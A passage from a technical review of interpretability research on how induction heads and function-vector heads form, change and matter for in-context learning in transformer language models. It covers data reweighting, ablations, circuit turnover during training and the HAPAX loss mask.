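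The researchers had used a different version of the influence function to predict a dependence on timing. This version uses the losses on two tokens, measured after each of many small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint. The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses. If the losses rise and fall together, learning one token should help with the other. This method needs no Hessian, and the model does not have to be at a minimum.

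It also allows influence to change sign during training. In a toy network that learned the properties of animals and plants, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, the losses on different repeated pairs became more strongly linked as training went on, and extra weight began to help at about the time this link was growing fastest. Perhaps an early model can improve on such tokens only by memorising particular pairs, which does not help with others.

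This does not contradict the substitution experiment by Chen and colleagues. They took documents from different points in training and used them all at the same point, which shows that the documents are interchangeable. A document's influence on induction therefore depends on both the document and the state of the model, so a single score can't capture it.

### Reweighting tokens throughout training

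Wang and Murfet changed the weight of individual tokens for the whole of training. They chose the tokens using susceptibilities, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference* to link parts of a model to patterns in its data.

To calculate a susceptibility, one varies the weights of a single head slightly around their trained values while keeping everything else fixed. These variations change both the model's overall loss and its loss on a particular token relative to the average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two changes. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that damaging the head tends to make the token harder to predict, so the head probably supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

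Baker and colleagues applied this to a model with two layers of eight heads, which gives 16 numbers for every token. They looked for the main directions in which these numbers varied. The first accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second accounted for only 1.8% in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. In the data, it separated repeated pairs from word endings. The same division of heads appeared in four independently trained models, so it is unlikely to be an accident, despite the direction's small share of the variation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since extended the method to Pythia-14M and reports responses to hundreds of patterns.

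If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weights of the data produces a change dμ = χ dh in the measures of the heads. Patterning reverses the calculation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here dμ is the change a researcher wants, and χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse of χ, gives the smallest change in the data that should produce it. For the induction circuit, this means reweighting tokens by their position along the second direction. Wang and Murfet gave tokens below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition, left tokens above 0 at a weight of 1, and interpolated in between. In the condition with a weight of 4, a token at −1 got a weight of 2.5.

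They trained four models in each condition. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. The normal models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

Ignoring repeated pairs prevents induction heads, as almost anyone would expect, because it removes most of the benefit of having them. The more notable result is that the researchers found the right tokens from the model's responses, without searching the text for repetition. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the responses to word parts, word endings and numbers, and every reweighted model they checked did worse on ordinary text than the normal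 one.

The contrast with the Pythia experiments helps explain why deleting documents only delayed the heads there. Chen and colleagues removed the most influential tenth of the documents for a limited time, and the rest still contained ordinary repetition. Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from all strongly repetitive tokens throughout training. Induction heads evidently need repetition in the training data, but it doesn't have to come from any particular set of documents.

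A second experiment used patterning to influence which of two mechanisms a model learned. Small transformers had to recognise correctly nested brackets, but the training data also allowed a simpler rule, counting whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each of three datasets and tested them on sequences where the two rules give different answers. Accuracy by the nesting rule averaged 0.31 with the original data. One modified dataset reduced it to 0.004, with all the models counting, and the other raised it to 0.50. According to the theory, the second change should have worked by making counting harder to represent, but it made nesting easier instead. The equation holds only for very small changes in the data, and the changes in this experiment were larger.

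### Does the data link induction heads to in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning in their retrained Pythia models. They scored it on Wikipedia text as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50, so a more negative score means a larger gain from context. Deleting the influential samples weakened both the induction heads and the gain from context, while duplicating them strengthened both. They present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible confounders.

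The experiment shows that the documents affect both the formation of induction heads and in-context learning. It is less clear whether in-context learning changes because of the heads, since the researchers intervened on the text and not on the heads. A long table or a file of settings could also teach a model to keep to a format or recognise a type of document, and either skill would lower the loss late in a text. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete the documents from the training data of a model with smeared keys, which make induction heads easier to form. If the heads then formed on time but the gain from context stayed small, the documents would have to affect in-context learning in some other way.

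Another complication is that Chen and colleagues' score averages over the first 50 tokens, including the first few, where the loss falls fastest and for many reasons. An intervention that changed only how well a model predicts the opening words of a text would therefore change this score, but not the token-loss difference of Olsson and colleagues, which starts at the 50th token.

Even if the heads are responsible, the result concerns a narrow kind of in-context learning. Later experiments that removed the incentive to copy suggest that loss differences mostly reflect copying, so a head that copies should improve them. The Pythia experiments did not measure few-shot accuracy, and Sabry and Belz's repeated snippets did not reliably improve it.

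## What becomes of induction heads later in training

Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens of training, but many models train on trillions. Their formation helps explain how a finished model learns in context only if those heads, or others that developed from them, still contribute to that learning when training ends. Later checkpoints suggest that many do not. In larger models, few-shot accuracy comes to depend mainly on function-vector heads, and some of the strongest early induction heads stop doing induction.

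### How researchers find function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models are seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The 45 tasks include antonyms, translation, capital cities, and picking an item from a list.

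The prefix-matching score identifies an induction head by where it attends. A function-vector head is identifiable by its effect on the answer, using a method from Eric Todd and colleagues. For antonyms, the method works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts that each contain ten correct pairs ("hot, cold; tall, short" and so on), and average the head's output over them.
2. Take a prompt that ends with "early" and shuffle its answers ("hot, short; tall, cold"), so that the pairs no longer demonstrate a task.
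3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer, "late".

The averaged prompts contain many different words but share the same task. If the average makes "late" more likely, it probably carries information about the task rather than about any particular word. A function vector is the sum of the averages from the strongest heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to a model's internal activity on shuffled prompts, most of the models recovered most of their normal accuracy, but Pythia 2.8B did not.

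The researchers then took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

### Ablation affects the two measures differently

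Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1% to 20% of the heads in each finished model by replacing each ablated head's output with its average. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads.

However, some of the removed heads scored well on both measures, and this overlap grew as the researchers removed more heads. They therefore repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two types of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

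Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the heads. Function-vector heads are by definition heads that improve answers on few-shot tasks, whereas the test for induction heads uses random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on the other 19. Even so, it would have been surprising if function-vector heads had not mattered. The more informative finding is that induction heads mattered so little once the overlap between the two groups was removed.

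The token-loss difference showed another pattern. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head had no clear effect on it. In those above 345 million, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This helps reconcile the results with the 2022 claim, based on the token-loss difference, that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

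Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three new models. All three apply 36 layers, but one uses eight of its layers twice and another starts small and gains layers during training. The researchers also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at every position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions.

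This explains how a head can matter a great deal for predicting text without affecting the token-loss difference. Take a model with a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and suppose two ablations have these effects:

| Heads removed | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
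| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, removing the function-vector heads does more damage at both positions, but the subtraction cancels it. Kapl and colleagues saw something similar in their ordinary 36-layer model, where function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for later tokens.

The division of labour also occurs outside few-shot prompts with a hidden rule. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens, from "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words or names by meaning. When they ablated the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the concept heads made the model worse at those three tasks but did not impair its copying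 of nonsense. The results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

Function-vector heads can also have opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks where the prompt labels pairs of numbers A or B according to an unstated rule. Some of the candidate heads supported the right label, and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed it. Ablating heads as a group measures only their net effect, so it can hide strong contributions that cancel out.

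The models did poorly on these tasks. Accuracy was 54.6% in the case that improved most, and guessing gives about 50%. The same heads might behave differently in a model that had mastered the rule. Some of the suppressing heads supported the right answer when Wang tested them on an antonym task.

### Function-vector heads appear later

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints to find out when each type develops. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, that is roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Both dates are approximate because there were so few checkpoints. The date for induction heads agrees with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which found that they emerge in most Pythia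 models soon after 2 billion tokens.

Prefix-matching scores jump and then level off or decline slightly, while function-vector scores climb gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the same time as induction heads appear, well before strong function-vector heads do, and then keeps improving. Induction heads may therefore have contributed to the early gains, but the ablations can't test this because they used fully trained models.

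In the models of Kapl and colleagues, few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference fell. The difference fell because predictions early in a text improved more than predictions late in it. A falling token-loss difference can therefore accompany better use of worked examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also traced individual heads through training. Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. These scores then declined as the function-vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse. The heads that ended up as the strongest induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

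### A precursor or a mixture

Yin and Steinhardt proposed two explanations. One is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, training first produces the simpler mechanism, then replaces it in some heads with one that works better on few-shot tasks. The one-way change in individual heads and the small effect of removing induction-only heads both support this. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers, which would fit a more complex computation that builds on earlier ones.

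Some function-vector heads have low prefix-matching scores throughout training, which is the main evidence against the idea that function-vector heads must start as induction heads. They might still need induction elsewhere in the model in order to form. Testing this requires intervening during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that a model still develops function-vector heads when it has no incentive to copy.

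The other explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. As a head takes on more functions, its attention pattern becomes more varied and its prefix-matching score falls, even though it can still do induction. This would account for the correlation between function-vector and prefix-matching scores. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without high prefix-matching scores greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. If few-shot learning depended on combining the two mechanisms, those heads should matter less.

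The researchers' objection is weaker than it looks because their ablation spared only the top 2% of induction heads, and a typical function-vector head ranks just below that group. Many of the heads they removed could therefore have retained some induction behaviour. Prefix-matching scores would also fall under either explanation, so they can't distinguish between the two. Testing whether function-vector heads still copy in some contexts late in training would help.

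Feucht and colleagues found partial support for the idea that concept induction heads develop from heads that copy single tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, some of the strongest concept induction heads had scored highly for single-token copying earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

### Turnover in the induction circuit

Tracing the final heads back through training misses early induction heads that became neither strong induction heads nor function-vector heads. Finding those requires testing every head again at each checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) did this for three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, trained on 300 billion and about 3 trillion tokens respectively. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 5 trillion tokens. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token.

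Xu's test used sequences of 256 random tokens in which a pair, A B, appears once and A appears again later. A head passed if, at the second A, its attention to B was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other position. For each model, Xu found the first checkpoint at which any head passed, then compared the heads that passed there with those that passed at the end of training.

The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If heads P and Q pass at first and heads P and R pass at the end, one head out of three is in both groups, so the similarity is 0.33. It is also 0.33 if only P passes at first and all three pass at the end. A value of 1 would mean the two groups are identical.

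The similarity was 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, heads only joined the circuit and none dropped out. In the other two, heads both joined and left:

- One Pythia head kept its role, with 172 times the typical attention at formation and 182 times at the end.
- Another Pythia head started almost as high, at 164, and declined to about the passing threshold of 50.
- A third did not pass at formation but reached 113 by the end.
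- OLMoE's two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

These were large changes in strong heads, so they can't be due to heads drifting slightly above or below the threshold. But the circuits are small, so a single head can change the overall similarity substantially. For example, 0.29 would fit two shared heads out of seven. If one more early head had lasted, the value would have been three out of seven, or 0.43. When Xu varied the threshold between 30 and 100, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

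The dates are also rough, because Xu studied only one training run of each model, with at most ten checkpoints per run. Induction heads are first detected in Pythia at about 6 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint is at 1.1 billion, so they could have formed at any point in between. OLMoE already has induction heads at its first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. They could have formed at any point before then, and may have replaced earlier ones.

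Other circuits in Pythia models show similar turnover. Tigges and colleagues studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". In Pythia 160M, one of the heads that copy the right name began doing so after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still found the name by the same steps.

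Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". They used Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M with different random starts. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten versions was 96.9%. Yet in every model, at least one of the three most important heads at step 2,000 was no longer in the top three at the end of training. That criterion is easy to meet, but the shift in Pythia 1B was clear. At first, two heads in the last layer accounted for almost all of the model's ability to make this choice, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

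Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit serves as scaffolding for a later, more specialised one, but they haven't tested this. Induction heads also replace one another during training, but this alone does not show that the later heads depended on the earlier ones. Because of this turnover, an account of how one head formed may not apply to the heads that do the same job in the finished model.

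### Where fading induction heads go

A head that no longer passes an induction test may no longer help with induction, or it may help in a way the test misses. To find out, Xu ablated fading heads and measured how often the model correctly predicted B after the second A. Each head had moved towards one of two attention patterns.

Some induction heads later became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence. In the sequence A B ... A, a duplicate-token head at the second A attends to the first A instead of to B, where an induction head would attend.

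| Heads removed from the finished model | Induction score at formation and at the end | Final attention pattern | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three fading heads | Fell in all three | Attention sink | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, layer 10, head 2 | 59, then 20 | Attention sink | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE, layer 6, head 1 | 156, then 1 | Duplicate-token | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, layer 3, head 15 | Never above 1 | Duplicate-token | −3.2 points |

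Removing the three Pythia heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 points at formation but made no difference by the end of training, so these heads had left the circuit. OLMoE's layer 6 head no longer passed the induction test but still contributed to the answer. The layer 3 head had never passed the test, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

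Finding a token's earlier occurrence could plausibly be one step of induction, as in the second type of circuit that Olsson and colleagues found evidence for in GPT-2. Xu's ablations do not show whether OLMoE works the same way.

Baseline accuracy was also low at the end of training, when the models predicted B correctly only about 4–5% of the time. A three-point drop would therefore remove most of their accuracy. Removing a single random set of heads could also change the result by several points, so Xu compared each effect with four to eight random sets. Accuracy must have been higher at formation, because removing a few heads then could lower it by more than ten points. The finished models may handle ordinary repetition much better than this artificial test suggests.

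Other heads become attention sinks too, not just induction heads. By the end of training, 58% of all heads in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo 1B were attention sinks by Xu's measure, and none of them changed back. The duplicate-token outcome appeared in only one model, so we can't tell how common it is.

### Copying early heads into a deeper model

In the models that Xu studied, each head had a fixed place from the start. Kapl and colleagues trained a model in which early heads were copied into new layers. It began with four layers, and at eight points during training they duplicated the four middle layers, bringing the total to 36. The copies started with identical weights and then trained independently. The researchers compared this model with an ordinary one that had all 36 layers from the start and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

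By the first duplication, after about 6.5 billion tokens, two heads in the four-layer model's third layer were already strong induction heads. The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished model and traced them back through the duplications. Ten of the 12 descended from those two early heads. The other two came from heads that scored low at first and developed induction behaviour later.

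Some of this is a direct result of copying, since a duplicate of a strong induction head starts out as one. But each original layer has only nine versions in the finished model, so versions of the two early heads make up just 18 of its 576 heads, or about 3%. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads are among those 18, even though the copies had been free to develop differently. The early duplications disrupted prefix matching, which recovered after further training.

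An induction head can also persist without remaining among the most important. One of the two original heads kept a high prefix-matching score but fell outside the top 12, which included three of its copies. Because the researchers started their family tree from the final heads, it does not show how many other early induction heads faded, as some did in Xu's models. The training run was also much shorter than those of OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which left less time for turnover.

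Function-vector heads developed later than induction heads in the grown model, as they had in Pythia. The 12 strongest came from eight ancestors, two of which accounted for six of the 12. Their inheritance was less concentrated than that of induction heads, perhaps because they had not yet developed when the first duplications took place.

The grown model also depended more on its induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of these heads, sparing the strongest function-vector heads, both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell further in the grown model. At the end of training, the grown model had higher prefix-matching scores, lower function-vector scores and better few-shot performance than the ordinary model. In both models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance.

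The two models had the same final depth and were trained on the same data, so this comparison is some evidence that how a model develops affects which heads it later relies on. But each model was trained only once, and the grown model used about 26% less computation during training because it was shallower for much of the time. Repeated runs would be needed to separate the effect of copying early heads from chance and from the other effects of starting with a shallow network.

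## Training a language model with the incentive to copy removed

Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads form, and some of those heads later become function-vector heads. The phase change could be a necessary step towards wider in-context abilities, or it could come before them without being needed for them. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to find out.

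Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter language models without rewarding them for completing repeated phrases, keeping the architecture and training text the same. The abrupt change disappeared, but the models still learned several tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. The researchers published the results as *In-Context Learning Without Copying* and later revised the paper under the title *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

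### Abstractive and extractive tasks

In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer is "pen", the first word in its list. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the prompt does not contain, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

The two kinds of task also depend on different parts of a model. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that removing MLP blocks harmed performance on an abstractive task, while performance on an extractive task held up even with many blocks removed.

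Şahin and colleagues used 34 abstractive tasks. Eight involved translating single words into English, and the other 26 came from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). If the phase change is necessary for in-context learning in general, a model that never goes through it should do badly on both these tasks and extractive ones.

### Why blocking the heads directly failed

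The researchers first tried to suppress induction heads by adding a prefix-matching penalty to the loss. When they calculated the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to avoid prefix matching on those sequences but kept copying in natural text.

Prefix-matching scores calculated on the training text fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences. It had learned to attend one position later than usual. In the text "violet lamp seven river violet", it attends to "seven" instead of "lamp". It can still predict "lamp" because a previous-token head has already recorded at "seven" that the token before it was "lamp".

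In another attempt, they gave new random weights to any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained normally. The model kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss, so the researchers changed the loss.

### The HAPAX loss mask

They called their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A token does not count towards the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. The excluded positions are

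M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j }

Here xⱼ is the token at position j. The loss is the average over the remaining positions. In "the cat sat. the cat sat", with the full stop as a separate token and spaces ignored, two positions drop out:

| Position | Token | Pair it completes | Has the pair occurred before? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | – | No prediction to score |
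| 2 | cat | the cat | No | Yes |
| 3 | sat | cat sat | No | Yes |
| 4 | . | sat . | No | Yes |
| 5 | the | . the | No | Yes |
| 6 | cat | the cat | Yes | No |
| 7 | sat | cat sat | Yes | No |

The second "the" still counts toward the loss because the full stop before it had not occurred earlier, so an induction head would have had no earlier match to copy from. The excluded tokens remain in the context, and the model can use them to predict later ones.

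HAPAX's mask removes the reward for copying, but it also rewards a model for avoiding exact continuations. At every position that counts toward the loss, the correct token differs from every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the text had continued "the dog" instead of "the cat", for example, "dog" would have counted, and an induction head that favoured "cat" would have raised the loss. This incentive affects how to interpret some of the results.

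### The training runs

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from the same random start, using the architecture and settings of Pythia 1B. They trained each on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps. The mask excluded 13.2 billion of them, or 31.7%.

They also trained a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, because a model can learn copying from nearly identical tokens. For example, "National" with and without a space in front are different tokens with similar vectors. The stricter mask treats such tokens as matches and excludes 52.5% of all positions.

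A control run excluded 31.7% of positions at random to test whether having fewer training examples could explain the results. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 2.70 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. Removing almost a third of the training signal therefore has little effect in itself, at least over this period. The control did not run to the end of training, so it provides weaker evidence about final few-shot accuracy.

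### Copying without a phase change

The researchers measured copying with sequences of 25 random tokens. They gave the model each sequence in full, then repeated it without the last token, which the model had to supply. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89% lower.

On repeated passages from Wikipedia, the HAPAX model's accuracy first rose and then declined. The rise was due to better general prediction, since accuracy was initially the same on passages that appeared only once. The decline is consistent with the mask discouraging exact repetition.

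HAPAX also did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy at picking the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Their scores jumped early in training, and many later declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head reached 0.8, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. Two further random starts gave similar results, with 8 and 9 heads in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models.

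The heads that still matched prefixes often did not copy. Among the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Counting high-scoring heads doesn't fully measure copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much a model gains when a block of 128 random tokens repeats. Five clear induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of that gain. Nearly all of it depended on a larger group of heads, including many that had almost no effect individually. The fall in repetition accuracy is therefore better evidence that HAPAX suppressed copying than the head count is.

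### Abstractive tasks without strong induction heads

The researchers tested the models on abstractive tasks with five worked examples in each prompt. In a second version of the test, they chose examples whose answers all differed from the right one. This matters for tasks with few possible answers, because a model can otherwise score points by repeating an answer from the prompt. The results for the 1-billion-parameter models were:

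| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, right answer excluded from examples | HAPAX, right answer excluded from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
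| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard test, HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a significant difference. When the examples left out the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28.

HAPAX and the ordinary model had similar averages in the standard test, but HAPAX did much worse on the three sentence-level tasks, which involve classifying news stories, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averaged about 20.4%, against 18.8% for the ordinary model.

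Some of the ordinary model's lead on sentence-level tasks came from repeating labels. For example, on a task about musicians' instruments with only four possible answers, the ordinary model scored 23.9%, about as well as guessing among them. When the examples didn't contain the right answer, it scored 0%. The HAPAX model scored 1.4% and 3.5% in the same two conditions, so neither model could really do the task.

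The second test has the opposite bias. In a sentiment task with two labels, if the right label is excluded from the examples, all five must have the wrong one. A model that avoids repetition therefore has an advantage even if it ignores the sentence. HAPAX scored 36.8% on this test and the ordinary model 2.7%, but the difference is not good evidence that HAPAX judged sentiment better.

The most convincing results come from tasks whose answers rarely recur, since excluding them changes little:

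- Accuracy at putting verbs into the past tense was 78.2% for HAPAX and 55.3% for the ordinary model.
- For plurals, it was 76.6% and 63.9%.
- For capital cities, it was 42.3% and 29.6%.

HAPAX's lead may come partly from making fewer copying errors, but avoiding repetition is not enough to produce the right past tense of a verb.

The timing also counts against the idea that the phase change is necessary. In the runs from two other random starts, the ordinary models' token-loss difference had peaked by step 1,600. With the right answer excluded, accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both the ordinary and the HAPAX models. It then rose at about the same time in both, even though the HAPAX models had skipped the phase change.

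Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model. Ablating them reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than ablating heads with high prefix-matching scores did. Function-vector heads can therefore form without many strong induction heads to develop from. They may still develop from induction heads in ordinary training, where strong ones are available.

### Token-loss difference mostly measures copying

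In the two additional ordinary runs, the token-loss difference rose to 0.45 nats and then settled at about 0.42. In the HAPAX runs, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

This might suggest that the HAPAX model made poor use of context, but a change in how often tokens complete repeated pairs can produce the same result. Such pairs become more common as a text gets longer. Suppose they account for 5% of tokens at position 50 and 25% at position 500, and that neither model gets any better at predicting the remaining tokens:

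| Model | Loss on repeated pairs | Loss on other tokens | Average loss at token 50 | Average loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 0.44 |
| HAPAX | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.27 | 3.53 | −0.26 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how copying alone can produce a difference of about 0.4, and how a model that avoids repetition can get a negative score while predicting everything else equally well.

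Şahin and colleagues tested this on texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model's token-loss difference rose gradually and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. HAPAX also had a lower loss at both positions. Both models therefore learned gradually to use context for predictions that exact copying could not supply.

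This suggests that the jump in token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads in their 2022 study mainly reflects the start of copying. The study's smeared-key experiment and small-model ablations used the same measure, so they too are mainly evidence about copying.

Copying may also help explain why the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes. If most of the difference comes from repeated pairs, it depends heavily on how common those pairs are in the text, which is the same for every model. Nobody has tested this explanation across model sizes.

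Other evidence distinguishes learning to copy from general progress in prediction. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) found that training loss falls quickly at first, while the ability to copy from context lags behind and then improves abruptly.

### What the mask left in place

The HAPAX model retained about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition. Perhaps this weak induction is enough for abstractive abilities to develop. If so, removing more of it should harm those abilities.

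Thresholded-HAPAX, which copied even less, had lower average accuracy on abstractive tasks than the ordinary model. It scored 10.9% in the standard test, against the ordinary model's 20.6%. With the right answer excluded, it scored 12.8%, against 15.1%.

The researchers attribute this to the stricter mask, which also removes useful training on words that are merely similar. The translation results support their explanation. A word and its translation usually have less similar vectors than words in the same language, so the mask removes less of that training, and translation accuracy rose from 4.3% to 7.9%. The model also scored 29.1% on capital cities, about the same as the ordinary model. But the experiment had no control that masked 52.5% of positions at random, so it cannot separate the effects of less copying from those of less training.

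Previous-token heads also formed in the HAPAX models. These heads have other uses, such as combining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens, so they are useful even without copying. Ablating two of them cut the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero but hurt the HAPAX models less. HAPAX therefore tests whether abstractive abilities need strong copying, but not whether they need the previous-token half of the induction circuit.

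The tasks were also difficult for models of this size. On 14 of the 34, both the ordinary and the HAPAX model scored below 10% in the standard test, so any harm from HAPAX training would be hard to detect there. The main comparison used a single random start. The main patterns held in additional runs, though these used different hardware and numerical precision.

Results from a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave further support. HAPAX averaged 25.2% in the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. But it still did much worse on sentence-level tasks, scoring 23.2% compared with 41.2%.

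Models can also do without many induction heads if something else copies for them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a module that assigns probabilities to earlier positions and adds up the probabilities of positions with the same token. This gives a second prediction, p_copy, which the model mixes with its usual one:

p = (1 − λ) p_usual + λ p_copy

The model learns when to rely on the copying module by adjusting λ, which lies between 0 and 1. In a test with 64 random tokens repeated once, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the module had four induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models. The models with the module also copied better and had a lower loss even on tokens they did not copy.

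This shows that a good language model doesn't need many induction heads, but not that it can do without copying, because Godey and Artzi supplied copying in another way, whereas HAPAX discouraged it. The more direct training signal that the module gives the rest of the model could also explain their results, since blocking that signal removed most of the benefit.

### A tendency towards induction in the initial weights

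The HAPAX model developed some prefix matching even though the mask gave it no reward for copying. To investigate why, Şahin and colleagues transferred part of a trained model's activity into an untrained one.

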